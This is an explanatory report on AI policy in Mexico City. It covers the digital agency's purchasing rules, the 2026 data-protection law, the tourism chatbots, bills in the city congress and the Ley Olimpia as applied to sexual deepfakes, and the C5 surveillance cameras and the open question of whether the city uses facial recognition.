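# AI policy in Mexico City: the digital agency, the city congress, the camera network and civil society

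## The digital agency and the rules for AI in city government

Mexico City is the capital of Mexico and one of the country's 32 federal entities, with much the same standing as a state. Its roughly nine million residents elect a head of government, a post Clara Brugada has held since October 2024, and a legislature, the Congreso de la Ciudad de México (the city congress). Sixteen boroughs, the alcaldías, run local services. The president, the federal ministries and the federal Congress are also in the city, so a news report about an AI bill "in Mexico City" can refer to either legislature. City laws bind the city's own authorities but not federal ministries, and federal law governs how private companies handle personal data.

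Several bodies recur in the city's AI policy. The Agencia Digital de Innovación Pública (ADIP) is the city government's digital agency. The C5 is the command centre that runs public video surveillance and the emergency lines. INFO CDMX is the autonomous institute that oversaw transparency and data protection until 2026. That year the city congress rewrote the laws on both and assigned the work to the Autoridad Garante Local (the local oversight authority), an office under the city comptroller. Outside government, the coalition IA2030Mx has brought together organisations from several sectors since 2018 and has proposed a national AI agenda.

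When a city department uses AI, the main rules come from two general laws that do not mention AI, one on digital government and one on personal data.

### ADIP and its say over purchases

In her first month as head of government, Claudia Sheinbaum promulgated the law that created ADIP, the *Ley de Operación e Innovación Digital para la Ciudad de México* (Gaceta Oficial de la Ciudad de México, 2018). Article 8 places the agency within the head of government's office and gives it technical, managerial and operational autonomy. The head of government appoints and removes its director at will. Article 10 adds an advisory council of seven specialists, who serve two years without pay. The director invites them, and the law leaves their powers to later regulations, so the council is at most a weak outside check.

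*Mexico City Digital Agency for Public Innovation* (2023), a Harvard report by Data-Smart City Solutions on the agency's early years, quotes its first director, José Antonio Peña Merino, describing this closeness to the mayor as "a privileged position". ADIP then had 750 staff. Merino later followed Sheinbaum into the federal government, where he took charge of the national digital agency, the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones. The two agencies have separate jurisdictions, and ADIP's decisions bind only the city's departments, public companies and boroughs.

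ADIP has broad powers over data. Article 14 lets it request all information that city bodies generate, within the limits of data-protection law, and makes it responsible for designing and running the city's information systems. It may also build a single data infrastructure that joins the records of every department and borough. Article 17 adds an inventory of the city's data, a unified information system, and the power to collect and analyse security data in real time, for instance to produce crime metrics. Anyone in the city government who wanted to train a predictive model on pooled public records would probably start with these articles.

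Most of ADIP's control over AI comes through purchasing. Article 31 requires a department that wants to buy information technology to ask the agency for a technical ruling (dictamen) and to obey it. Article 32 gives ADIP the power to issue these rulings. Under Article 44, buying software against an adverse ruling is an administrative offence. That clause doesn't cover an official who never asks for a ruling, but Article 42 does, because it makes any breach of the law a ground for discipline.

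The law is much less clear about what ADIP must look for. Its principles for technology policy are openness, scalability, interoperability, privacy and the protection of personal data. A separate principle requires "ethical" use of information, which the law defines as use for lawful and ethical ends and not for private profit. The principles do not mention accuracy or bias in software. ADIP could fill this gap without a new law, since Article 32 allows it to issue technology guidelines that all city bodies must follow. ADIP's *Política de Gobierno Digital de la Ciudad de México* (2019) is broadly of this kind and sets out principles for improving public services through technology. A 2024 bill in the city congress would have gone further and made the agency an auditor of algorithms.

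### What the data-protection law adds

The city congress passed a new data-protection law, the *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados*, on 31 May 2026, and the Gaceta Oficial de la Ciudad de México published it on 13 July. It replaced a 2018 law and covers the city's executive, legislature, courts, autonomous bodies and boroughs. Its definition of "processing" includes any manual or automated operation on personal data, so the law needs no special clause to cover an AI tool that handles residents' records.

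As a starting point, Article 12 requires prior consent that is free, specific, informed and unequivocal, and silence does not count. For sensitive data, such as health, biometrics or political opinions, Article 14 requires express consent by signature or a similar means. Article 15 lists twelve exceptions, and the first is very wide: an authority needs no consent when it collects data to exercise its legal powers. Most of what a government does with personal data fits that description. Under the same article, authorities must read the exceptions strictly, ask for consent when in doubt, and carry the burden of proof. How much protection residents get depends on whether officials and judges give more weight to the exceptions or to these limits on them.

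Article 27 sets three levels of security. The basic level applies to every system. Tax and financial records need the medium level, as do systems that allow any kind of profiling or an evaluation of someone's personality. The high level covers health, biometric and genetic data and anything authorities collect for policing.

The law also provides for an impact assessment, which Article 3 defines as a document in which an authority weighs the effects of a planned system on personal data and looks for ways to reduce the risks. An authority must file one before it launches or changes technology that involves "intensive or relevant" processing. The factors in Article 75 include the number of people, the sensitivity of the data and the state of the technology. But under Article 73 the authority that wants the system makes the first judgement, and the oversight body's recommendations are not binding.

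Article 47 is the closest thing to a rule on AI. It lets a person object to automated processing that has unwanted legal effects on them or significantly affects their interests, rights or freedoms. This applies only if the processing is meant to evaluate personal aspects "without human intervention", or to analyse or predict things like economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

### From an autonomous institute to the comptroller

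Enforcement passes to a new office. The Gaceta Oficial de la Ciudad de México's *Ley de Transparencia para el Acceso y Socialización de la Información* (2026), also of 13 July, defines the local oversight authority as a unit of the comptroller's ministry with technical and operational autonomy. Another decree of the same date changed references to the old institute in about twenty other city laws, including ADIP's. The same gazette carried a reform of the organic law of the city's executive, according to the Suprema Corte's *Síntesis de la Gaceta Oficial de la Ciudad de México* (2026).

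Under the data-protection law's transitional articles, INFO CDMX keeps its functions until the new office starts operating. The office then inherits the pending cases, but gets no budget increase for the current fiscal year.

The clearest loss is separation from the executive. INFO CDMX was outside it, whereas the comptroller sits in the head of government's cabinet and signed the decree that promulgated the new data law. ADIP, which holds or can request most of the city's data, also reports to the head of government, so a resident with a complaint against ADIP will take it to another part of the same administration. Formal autonomy may reduce this problem, and the transparency law lists independence among the office's principles. But ADIP also has "technical autonomy", and the head of government can dismiss its director at any time.

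The change may speed up disciplinary cases over misused data, because the comptroller's ministry already investigates misconduct by officials. The office can inspect databases, and authorities may not refuse it access by calling the contents confidential. Its rulings on appeals are final for the authority concerned. It can impose fines of 150 to 1,500 times the daily value of the UMA, the unit Mexican law uses for fines, and officials cannot pay them with public money. An autonomous institute could hold all of these powers too, so the case for the change rests mainly on speed and cost, which can only be judged in practice.

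Under the new arrangement, the local oversight authority covers city departments and boroughs, while the courts, the city congress and the autonomous bodies each use their own internal control office. The federal government uses a similar model, with an oversight body inside its anti-corruption ministry.

### A hypothetical purchase

In an invented case, a city welfare department has 40,000 applications for a cash benefit and money for 10,000 households. It wants to buy an AI tool that ranks the applications by need. The vendor proposes to train the tool on the department's past decisions.

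The department first asks ADIP for a technical ruling. ADIP checks whether the software works with the city's other systems, whether it duplicates something the city already owns, and how it protects data. It might also ask how often the model gets the ranking wrong, as a careful official would, but the digital innovation law does not require it to. A favourable ruling would be valid without any test results.

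Because the vendor will handle personal data on the department's behalf, Article 59 of the data-protection law requires the contract to limit the vendor to the department's instructions, oblige it to keep the data secure and confidential, and make it return or delete the data when the contract ends. The training plan would use details that past applicants provided to obtain a benefit. Article 10 requires express consent before an authority uses data for a different purpose, but Article 9 treats statistical uses as compatible with the original one. The law does not settle whether training a model counts as a statistical use, though the department would presumably argue that it does.

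The department can use the data in the new applications without consent, under its legal powers, if it can prove that the exception applies. It publishes a notice in the gazette and registers the data system with the local oversight authority. The register lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the possible transfers, the retention period and the security measures. It does not record whether the system uses a model or what the model's error rate is. A ranking of households by need is a profile, so the system needs at least medium security, and high security if the forms include information about disability or illness.

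Then the department decides whether the processing is "intensive or relevant", which would be hard to deny for a tool that covers 40,000 people and uses health data. It files an impact assessment at least thirty working days before launch, and the oversight authority has thirty working days to give its opinion, so the opinion can arrive on launch day. The department may ignore the recommendations. If it believes that waiting would compromise the programme's aims, Article 78 lets it file the assessment twenty working days after launch.

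By now three offices have looked at the purchase, but possibly none of them has tested the model. A proper test would run it on old applications that experienced caseworkers had reviewed independently, count the errors, and compare the counts between groups, such as women and men or residents of different boroughs. Neither the digital innovation law nor the data-protection law requires the vendor, the department, ADIP or the oversight authority to do this. One could argue that a wrong score breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate, because a score is information about a person, but that argument would help only someone who already knew the score was wrong.

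Suppose a resident comes 10,400th and gets nothing. She can ask to see her data and object under Article 47. The department replies that an official reviewed and signed the final list, so there was human intervention. Her lawyer can argue that in the Spanish text "without human intervention" follows "evaluate" and may not limit "analyse or predict", which is what the tool does with her economic situation. If the department wins that argument, she can still object under the other half of the article, which covers lawful processing that would harm her if it continued.

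Winning might not help the applicant much. Article 47 gives her a right to stop the processing, but not to get an explanation of the score or a new decision by a person. If the department stops processing her data, she may drop out of the ranking.

The process can also take up to 88 working days, or more than four months, by which time the department has probably spent the money. The department has fifteen working days to reply and can take fifteen more. The resident then has fifteen to appeal. The oversight authority has three to admit the case and thirty to decide, with a possible extension of ten. If it never decides, under Article 110 its silence counts as confirmation of the department's answer. The resident's next step would be an amparo, a constitutional suit in the federal courts.

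A complaint looks like a more promising way to get the model itself tested. Anyone may report a suspected breach of the law, and the oversight authority can then open a verification, examine the department's systems for up to fifty working days and order corrective measures. Nothing stops it from asking for a proper test at that stage, but it may not have the staff to judge the results, since the office is new and has no extra money.

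### The chatbots

The AI that ADIP has released to residents and visitors is a WhatsApp chatbot, which is more modest than a benefits tool. The city launched it under Martí Batres, head of government from 2023 to 2024. El Cronista's *Lanzan un nuevo sistema de alertas para celulares* probably refers to this chatbot when it describes a virtual assistant for answering questions and handling official procedures.

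The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, described a second project in *A GenAI-powered chatbot for Mexico City*. ODI was building a proof of concept with ADIP and Faculty AI, a British AI company, and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office paid for it. The chatbot was meant to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to give real-time information on transport, weather, museums, restaurants and cultural events ahead of the 2026 football World Cup. The partners also promised training for city staff, better open data, an exchange with London's digital officials and published frameworks that other cities could copy. ODI particularly emphasised the data, because a chatbot that draws on an outdated events listing will give outdated answers however good its language model is.

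The chatbot Xoli followed in 2026, before the World Cup opened in June. It appears as an axolotl, the salamander native to the Xochimilco area of the city, and answers in Spanish and English on WhatsApp and on the city's tourism site. Vocero described it as a mix of decision trees and AI. Users can click through a fixed menu or type an open question, such as which museums suit children. Designers write each path in a decision tree in advance, so less can go wrong than with free text, which is more flexible but harder to check. The city advised users to write whole words, give dates and places, and keep to tourism. It plans to keep the service running after the tournament.

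Xoli may well be the finished version of the ODI project, since the agency, topics and World Cup deadline match. But ODI does not name Xoli, and neither Vocero nor Mexico News Daily's *CDMX launches axolotl chatbot to help visitors* mentions ODI or Faculty. Mexico News Daily also describes different partners, reporting that city authorities developed Xoli with support from the federal government. The two projects could share code or data, or ADIP could have run them side by side.

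None of these accounts includes the number of users, the share of correct answers or a comparison with the tourist information the city offered before. At the launch, Ángel Tamariz, ADIP's current director, called the tool "an open window to our city", and the tourism minister, Alejandra Frausto, said it would help visitors find their way among more than 3,000 activities a day. Both were expressing hopes for the tool. A wrong answer from Xoli can waste a tourist's afternoon, but the stakes are low, which also makes it easy to publish an evaluation of the system.

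Under ADIP's *Privacy Policy* for the site that hosts Xoli, ADIP's own transparency unit receives requests to access, correct or delete personal data, or to object to its use. Under the 2026 law, anyone dissatisfied with the reply would appeal to the comptroller's new office.

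## AI bills and sexual deepfakes in the city congress

No rule requires anyone to test the hypothetical welfare tool before a department uses it. A bill that reached the city congress in October 2024 would have required audits of such systems. Much of the later debate has been about sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images, video or audio of a real person made or altered with AI.

### From bill to decree

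City deputies, the head of government, the boroughs, the city's high court and large enough groups of citizens can introduce bills, as can autonomous bodies within their own fields. A committee studies the bill and writes a report that recommends passing, changing or rejecting it. Deputies call this report a dictamen, the same word used for ADIP's technical rulings, but the committee's report is not binding. If the full chamber votes for the text, the head of government promulgates it or sends it back with objections. The text becomes binding only after the city's gazette publishes it as a decree.

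An exhortation (exhorto) is much weaker. The chamber votes to ask an authority to do something, and the authority can ignore the request. A headline that the congress "approved" something on AI may refer to any of these steps.

### The 2024 bill on AI in public bodies

INFO CDMX, then the city's data-protection institute, introduced the October 2024 bill. Two of its commissioners, Arístides Guerrero and Julio César Bonilla, led the effort. Valverde (2024), in *Info CDMX Proposes AI Regulation Bill Focused on Ethics & Safety*, reported that the bill covered the public sector and private entities that receive public funds. It would have covered the welfare department and probably its vendor, but not a bank that scores its own customers or a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs.

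Under the bill, ADIP would have audited algorithms to check that they worked fairly and safely, and INFO CDMX would have received and followed up residents' complaints. Sanctions would have ranged from a warning to fines of more than 160,000 pesos (about US$8,000), temporary suspension of the system and revocation of licences. Measured in UMA, the maximum fine was about the same as in the city's current data-protection law. A fine of that size would hurt an individual official but barely affect a large technology company.

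Suspension would have been the more useful power, because it would have stopped the welfare ranking for all 40,000 applicants while someone looked for the fault. Under the present law, an applicant who objects to the ranking can at best get her own data removed from it. It is less clear how revoking a licence would work against a department, which doesn't normally need one to run software. That sanction may have been meant for the private recipients of public money.

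The choice of auditor is harder to defend. ADIP builds some of the city's systems and approves the purchase of others, so it would often have audited its own work. If it had approved the welfare tool in March and found in September that the tool ranked disabled applicants too low, it would have had to publicise a problem it had allowed. Its director would also have had to embarrass another department under the same head of government.

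There is still a case for giving ADIP the job, since it has engineers and access to the data, and few other city bodies have either. An audit of a working system can also catch errors that nobody could have seen at purchase. A better design might have let ADIP audit only the systems it had no part in and sent the rest to an outside team, such as a university department. It could also have required ADIP to publish the test data and error rates. The original bill included a partial check because complaints would have gone to an autonomous institute, but after the 2026 reforms they would go to the comptroller.

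INFO CDMX and the city congress planned two forums on the algorithms bill, in a format Mexican legislatures call open parliament. The programme, INFO CDMX's *Foros de Parlamento Abierto* (2024), scheduled the first for 13 November at the institute and the second for 27 November in the congress's auditorium. It listed 28 speakers, including the heads of ADIP and the federal digital agency, the British ambassador, several academics and people from Huawei and the online lender Kueski. Thirteen people were to share only 100 minutes in the main session on the 13th, and each forum had twenty minutes for questions from the public. Codeando México, a civic technology group, appeared only on the list of special guests, with its attendance unconfirmed.

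The bill seems to have stalled after that. There is no public record of a committee report or a vote, and the city congress did not include algorithm audits in the data-protection law it passed in 2026. According to INFO CDMX's *Guia Preguntas Frecuentes Nuevas Leyes*, the office that would handle complaints under the bill will disappear once the head of government creates its successor by decree. Anyone who revived the bill would have to rewrite that part.

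The city's powers limit a second proposal. Vocero's *Congreso de CDMX analiza impacto de la IA en la propiedad intelectual* describes a forum at which voice artists told deputies that AI could copy their voices and take their work. Paulo Emilio García González, a deputy from Morena, the governing party, promised a bill that would guarantee the authenticity of human work and treat the voice as a creative work with intellectual property rights. Copyright, industrial property and labour law are all federal in Mexico, so the city congress can send a bill on them to the federal Congress but cannot change those laws itself.

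### What the Ley Olimpia covers

The city has more room to legislate in criminal law, because the capital, like each state, has its own penal code alongside the federal one. The Ley Olimpia is a set of reforms to these codes and related laws, rather than a single statute. It is named after Olimpia Coral, who became an activist after an intimate video of her circulated in 2012.

Data Noticias quotes the two parts of the resulting offence against sexual intimacy. The first punishes anyone who records, photographs or makes intimate sexual videos of a person, "reales o simulados" (real or simulated), without consent or by deceit. The second punishes anyone who shows, distributes, sells, offers or shares intimate sexual images, audio or video of a person, knowing that the person has not consented. The city's penal code sets a prison term of four to six years, and the federal code three to six.

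A person who makes a sexual deepfake in Mexico City can already go to prison. The prosecutor must show that the content is sexual, that it depicts a particular person who did not consent, and that the accused made it. Whether the accused used AI, an ordinary photo editor or paper collage makes no legal difference.

The wording has two gaps that could help a defendant. The word "simulated" appears in the part about making material but not in the part about sharing it, so someone who forwards another person's deepfake could argue that the image is not really intimate content "of a person". Most judges would probably reject that argument, because the image is made to show the victim's face. The second gap is more serious. Neither part mentions possession, so a prosecutor who finds thousands of such images on a device still has to prove who made or shared them.

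### The Diego N. case

In October 2023 students at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional (IPN), a large public university in the city, accused a classmate of photographing them without consent and using AI to remove their clothes from the images. The press calls him Diego N., following the Mexican custom of withholding a defendant's surname. The students said they had found about 50,000 edited photographs on his iPad, and the IPN expelled him, according to Generación Universitaria's *IPN expulsa a alumno que editaba fotos de compañeras con IA*. Eight women went to prosecutors. He was in custody when his trial began in late 2024. Día a Día described the trial as the first in Latin America for digital violence committed with AI.

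On 4 December 2024 Judge Francisco Salazar Silva acquitted him on the first two complaints. The complainants' lawyer, Valeria Martínez Mondragón, told reporters outside the court that the judge did not consider the 166,900 photographs and 2,012 videos found on the iPad to be sufficient proof (El Venezolano, 2024). The columnist Rodríguez Campos writes that the device held both real and altered images, so the total is a poor measure of how many deepfakes there were.

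This account comes from the losing side, but it fits the wording of the offence. The iPad showed that Diego N. had the images, but did not by itself show that he had made or sold them. However, there are rarely witnesses to photo editing, and courts often convict people of forgery and fraud on circumstantial evidence. According to Radio Fórmula's *Violencia digital contra periodistas* (2024), the lawyer accused the judge of misogyny. She announced an appeal, but its outcome is unclear. Six more investigations were still open.

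In March 2024 the city's prosecutors had also accused him of storing photographs of minors engaged in sexual acts, which the law treats as a form of human trafficking, La Silla Rota's *LEY OLIMPIA* reported. In May 2025 a court sentenced him to five years in prison on this child pornography charge, according to the student collective whose announcement appears in Ground News' *Sentenced to Five Years in Prison Diego N, a Former Student*. The most likely explanation for the different results of the two charges is that the contents of a device can prove most of the case when storage is itself the crime, but much less when the crime is making or sharing.

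The judgments would settle the matter, but they are hard for an outsider to find. In August 2025 someone asked the city's high court for public versions of all of them. The court first demanded the case number and the defendant's full name, which the applicant said only the parties could know. It then pointed the applicant to its online database of rulings, which users search by court, year and quarter. INFO CDMX dismissed the applicant's appeal as moot that October (*Recurso de Revisión en materia de Acceso a la Información Pública*, 2025).

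The applicant had also quoted a request from the city congress to Judge Salazar Silva. Deputies asked him to "validate" the evidence, deliver a just sentence and apply the Ley Olimpia without restriction. The wording suggests that they sent it before the verdict. The request had no legal force, and rightly so, because a legislature shouldn't tell a judge how to assess the evidence in a criminal trial.

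A stronger case would have linked the defendant to the making of each image. Investigators would copy the device, preserving the time and origin of every file, then match each altered picture to an original in the same camera roll. Records from the editing app could show which account uploaded the original and when. Messages and payments would matter more than the images for the charge of selling. Some of this evidence disappears quickly, so investigators would need to start in the first days after a complaint.

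### Whether to name AI in the penal code

The acquittal led to calls for a new offence. The following week, President Sheinbaum said lawmakers should make sexual violence committed with AI a crime because judges had to deal with new forms of violence, El Cronista reported. The federal Chamber of Deputies later voted unanimously to amend the federal penal code. According to El Cronista, the amendment would punish people who share intimate images, video or audio without consent, whether the material is real, simulated or edited. This would close the gap over sharing in the federal code, but one chamber's vote does not make the amendment law, and it would not change the city's code.

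Supporters have a reasonable case for naming AI in the law. A judge who has never seen a deepfake trial may hesitate to apply a word like "simulated" to a technology that lawmakers had hardly heard of when they wrote the law. A specific offence would also signal to police and prosecutors that they should take these complaints seriously, and it might deter students who see an undressing app as a joke.

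But it would have done little for the two women whose complaints failed. If using AI became an element of the crime, prosecutors would have to prove that too, and a defendant could say he had used ordinary editing software. Lawmakers could avoid this by punishing simulated images made "by any means, including AI", and by repeating the word "simulated" in the part about sharing. They could also criminalize possessing such images with intent to distribute them, though a court would need evidence of that intent.

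On 6 October 2026 the city congress approved a softer measure, an exhortation proposed by Ángel Augusto Tamariz Sánchez, a Morena deputy. He has the same full name as the head of ADIP in the 2024 forum programme and is presumably the same person. Valle (2026), in *Piden reforzar atención a mujeres ante imágenes sexuales generadas con inteligencia artificial*, reports that the congress asked the police and women's ministries to strengthen prevention, support and investigation. Tamariz wants the cyber police, who patrol the internet and handle digital evidence, to work with the women's ministry's helpline, LUNA support units and network of lawyers.

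In his speech, Tamariz named three problems from the IPN case: tracing where an image came from, preserving its metadata and proving that AI had altered it. He was right to focus on evidence, which is where the prosecution seems to have failed. But as reported, the exhortation is not addressed to the prosecutor's office, which has to build the case, and neither ministry is obliged to act on it.

San Luis Potosí, a state north of the capital, shows the risk of writing AI offences too broadly. In November 2025 it added three to its penal code. They cover using AI to simulate a real person's appearance, voice or gestures without consent (one to three years in prison), AI-made disinformation that causes public alarm (two to five years) and fake statements attributed to public authorities (three to six years). The national human rights commission (CNDH) asked the Supreme Court to strike down all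 three in its *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025).

The commission argued that the conduct was not serious enough for criminal law, which the state should use only as a last resort. It also argued that the wording was too vague for people to know what was forbidden, and that the offences would discourage criticism and public debate. The limits of the parody exemption support this last objection. The exemption protects a satirist who clones a governor's voice only if the circumstances do not show an intent to harm the governor's reputation, and satirists often intend to harm politicians' reputations.

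These objections apply much less to the Ley Olimpia offence, which covers only intimate sexual content. Banning fake nudes of classmates, for example, hardly restricts public debate. A crude sexual cartoon of a politician is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a drawing counts as "simulated". If the city congress amends its code, keeping the limit to sexual content would be safer than copying a general ban on imitating people.

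### Federal plans and other states

The federal government has so far only advised the city on AI. On 29 January 2026 the federal science ministry (Secihti) and the federal digital agency presented ten ethical principles, Secihti's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026). The second principle requires a responsible human for every decision that AI supports. The third says authorities should not automate a decision they cannot explain, and the sixth asks for an assessment of social effects before and during use. Together these would give the rejected welfare applicant much of what she lacks under city law, including a reasonable account of how the department reached its decision. But the document offers the principles as guidance and has no penalties or complaints procedure, so she could not enforce them against a city department.

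A constitutional reform could change the city's position far more. On 6 August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's federal deputies, presented a bill to let the federal Congress legislate on the use and implementation of AI systems, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). The bill would amend section XVII of Article 73, the article that lists the federal Congress's powers, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). That section already covers telecommunications and the internet. The Senate had been working on the subject separately. Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026) mentioned a committee report in preparation and a bill for a constitutional reform with a general law.

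The reform was probably still pending in mid-September. La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that a group of federal deputies would back the president's call to regulate AI in politics "una vez aprobada" the reform, which can mean "once it passes" or "now that it has passed". The first reading fits better with a bill only five weeks old. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each federal chamber and then approval by most state legislatures. The city congress takes part in that last step, so its deputies may vote on a reform that would reduce their own powers.

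How much it reduces them depends on the kind of law that follows. If AI became a purely federal matter, a new version of the INFO CDMX bill could be challenged, although the city could defend it as rules for its own offices. In Mexico, a general law divides a subject between the federation and the states, usually leaving both with duties. Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argues for a general law based on cooperation between the levels of government. The city's offence against sexual intimacy should survive in either case because it protects people from harm and does not regulate AI as such, which is another reason to keep its wording technology-neutral.

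Other states have passed AI bills without waiting for the federal Congress. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) counted about 200 AI bills in state legislatures by August 2026, of which 39 had passed, though only two states had defined AI. When INFO CDMX introduced its bill in 2024, Valverde wrote that it would make Mexico City the first place in the country to regulate AI. Other states have since moved ahead of the city, but the number of bills passed is a poor measure of protection. San Luis Potosí has three AI offences that the human rights commission considers unconstitutional, while Mexico City's older and narrower offence already covers making sexual deepfakes.

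## The C5 cameras and the dispute over facial recognition

The C5 runs almost 120,000 cameras on Mexico City's streets. The 2008 law that governs them does not mention facial recognition, software that identifies or verifies a person by comparing a face in an image with stored faces. It is unclear whether the city uses such software. News reports often treat every camera with some analytic function as if it could recognise people.

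### From the street to the courtroom

The cameras send their images over optical fibre to the C5, and regional centres called C2 watch their own zones. Guzmán Arenas (2023), in *Cámaras con Inteligencia Artificial para las vías públicas de la CdMx*, describes operators who watch by eye, and writes that in camera systems generally one person watches up to sixteen images on a screen. At that ratio, watching all of today's cameras at once would take about 7,500 people, so most footage presumably goes unwatched unless something happens.

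Residents often tell the operator where to look by calling 911 or pressing the help button on one of the new street posts, which the city calls totems. C5 (2025) explained to residents of one neighbourhood that September that the button sounds an alarm and connects the caller to the local C2. A dispatcher there checks the cameras and sends police or paramedics if necessary.

The Asamblea Legislativa del Distrito Federal's *Ley que Regula el Uso de Tecnología para la Seguridad Pública* (2008), last amended in December 2020, governs what happens to the footage afterwards. Article 15 limits the use of images and sound to preventing, investigating and punishing crimes and administrative offences, to juvenile justice, and to an immediate response when the footage shows an offence. Article 5 bans police cameras inside homes and bans installing them anywhere to obtain personal or family information.

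Article 9 of the law leaves the retention period for recordings to separate regulations. Guzmán Arenas says camera systems typically keep recordings for two weeks. That isn't a rule for the C5, but it suggests that a victim who needs a recording should ask prosecutors to request it within days.

Under Articles 24 and 31, the police ministry must send footage as soon as possible to any prosecutor, judge or city administrative authority that needs it for its work. The ministry can ask only for the case number and the office handling the case, and the law does not require a judge's approval. Staff who handle recordings may not keep copies, and a breach is a serious administrative offence.

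Before a court can weigh the footage, Article 33 requires a signed statement saying when, where and with what technology the police obtained it, and confirming that nobody altered it. The police must also attach a certified record of everyone who has held the recording. Article 34 gives the footage full weight as proof of the objective facts it shows, and only circumstantial weight for anything else. A clear recording of a man breaking a shop window would prove that the man in the picture broke it, but a program's estimate of who he is would probably be circumstantial evidence.

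### Posts, cameras and official counts

The city's first cameras monitored its 20 worst road junctions in the late 1970s, according to Peña González's *La fortaleza capitalina*, a study from El Colegio de México. There were 8,286 cameras in 2011, 15,310 in 2018 and more than 75,000 in 2023. The C5's annual spending fell from 2.66 billion pesos in 2018 to 1.53 billion in 2023, so it spent far less per camera.

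In September 2025 the C5 had 83,414 cameras. It planned to add 15,200 posts with two cameras each, one of them with a 360-degree view. These 30,400 new cameras would bring the total to 113,814.

Progress reports then confused posts with cameras. Vocero reported that the C5 had installed 11,679 "new cameras" by 30 November, out of a goal of 15,200 "units" for the end of 2025. Since 15,200 is the number of posts, the 11,679 were almost certainly posts too, with about 23,400 cameras on them. The schedule also slipped. The C5 told residents of Tlalpan that it was aiming for 113,000 active cameras by the end of December (C5, 2025), but its coordinator, Salvador Guerrero Chiprés, later said that the last posts would be in place by April 2026.

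On 1 June 2026, shortly before the World Cup, C5 (2026) announced 119,653 cameras at 48,387 points, or about two and a half per point. This was 5,839 more cameras than planned, and C5 did not explain the difference in the announcement. The new total includes plate-reading cameras, which the older one may have left out. C5 also said 12.3 percent of the cameras were at sites linked to the tournament, but the number it gave, 14,472, is 12.1 percent of the total. It would be 12.3 percent of about 117,700, so C5 may have updated one figure but not the other.

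Mejía (2026) reported in *C5 CDMX multiplica 14 veces cámaras de vigilancia en 15 años* that the camera count was still almost 120,000 that October, fourteen times as many as fifteen years earlier. Guerrero Chiprés said in August that 6,182 cameras were nearing the end of their useful life.

Operators can also view feeds from cameras the city does not own. Article 17 of the 2008 law lets private owners connect their cameras to the police system, mainly so that police can respond quickly to incidents. According to C5 (2026), deputies from the opposition party PAN suggested strengthening these connections during a visit in February 2026.

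A larger extension is planned with the State of Mexico, which surrounds the capital on three sides. The first stage of the "C5 Metropolitano" would link at least 6,590 cameras near the boundary. unomásuno's *C5 Metropolitano unirá 6 mil 590 cámaras entre CDMX y Edomex* reported in October 2026 that each side would see live images from up to one kilometre inside the other's territory. The aim is to make crimes easier to follow across the boundary, according to Mejía's *C5 Metropolitano conectará 6 mil 590 cámaras de vigilancia* (2026). Article 37 requires the city to make sure that authorities receiving its footage handle it in line with the city's own law, which would be important if a partner ran facial recognition on the images.

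### What the cameras can recognise

All of the C5's cameras can supply video for live viewing or recording, and some also read number plates. Their software turns the picture of a plate into characters, looks them up in a database of vehicles of interest and raises an alert if the car is listed (Martínez Gil, 2026, *Nuevas cámaras en CDMX que leen la placa*). In 2025 the city police said that the C5 had 772 plate-reading sensors covering 7,703 lanes. That is about ten lanes per sensor, which is a lot for one camera, so "sensor" may mean a site with several.

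Martínez Gil reported in August 2026 that the new posts can also detect people and vehicles. This kind of software registers that a person is in the picture but does not identify them. It is unclear whether the equipment sends operators automatic alerts.

In 2023 Guzmán Arenas was still proposing such alerts for the C5. In his design, a computer would learn roughly 200 normal scenes for each camera, such as an empty street at night or traffic in the rain. It would sound an alarm and put a red frame around anything that did not match, and a person would decide what to do. He assumed that each camera always has the same view, so the design would not suit cameras that turn and zoom.

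It is much harder to establish whether the city uses facial recognition. The C5's announcements of September 2025 and June 2026 describe the equipment without mentioning it, which leaves open whether the C5 or the police have tested or bought the software. Article 23 of the 2008 law lets the police ministry withhold technical specifications and methods that are useful for crime intelligence, so the ministry might say nothing whether or not they have. Inspecting the cameras wouldn't settle the question either, because facial recognition can run on a separate computer using video from ordinary cameras, so the city could start using it without changing the equipment on the street.

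A change to the police ministry's internal regulations on 15 June 2026 doesn't settle the question. The Suprema Corte's summary of the decree lists dozens of amended articles and a block of seventeen new ones, but only by number. Such regulations normally assign tasks to offices, so a new article that mentioned facial recognition would show which unit was responsible for it, but not whether that unit had a working system.

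Reports about other camera systems add to the confusion. In November 2025 the Navy was planning more than 3,000 cameras with facial recognition, plate reading and behaviour analysis at Mexico City's international airport, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras to Monitor Mexico City Airport*, a machine-written summary of press reports. The airport is in the capital, but the Navy is a federal force and the C5 does not run the airport's cameras. Biometric Update's *Flawed investigations, camera limitations plague Mexico City's surveillance system* mentions that Marcelo Ebrard promised facial recognition cameras across the country when he was seeking the presidency in 2023. Ebrard had promulgated the 2008 law as the city's head of government, but his promise was about a national plan and is not evidence of what the C5 had.

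If the city did want to identify faces, both supporters and opponents could cite the 2008 law. Article 1 covers the analysis of images to produce intelligence for preventing crime, which is broad enough to include almost any software. Opponents could reply that cameras used to identify passers-by collect personal information, and Article 5 forbids installing cameras for that purpose. The provision on immediate response would not help the police much, because it applies when footage shows an offence, and a wanted person going about daily life is not committing one. A technology this intrusive should have explicit rules, which the city congress could write before anyone buys the software.

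### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The city presents the expansion as a way to get help to people faster and prevent crime. Mexico News Daily's *Over 30,000 new street cameras will make CDMX the most monitored city* reports that the 30,400 new cameras cost over 445 million pesos (about US$23 million) and that the city chose sites with high crime, important facilities or many tourists. It also reports that high-impact crime fell by 23 percent, vehicle theft by 25 percent and robbery of pedestrians by 20 percent after the rollout began in 2010, but it gives no end date or method for these figures. The timing alone doesn't show that the cameras caused the declines, and the article notes that some studies have cast doubt on whether cameras have any effect.

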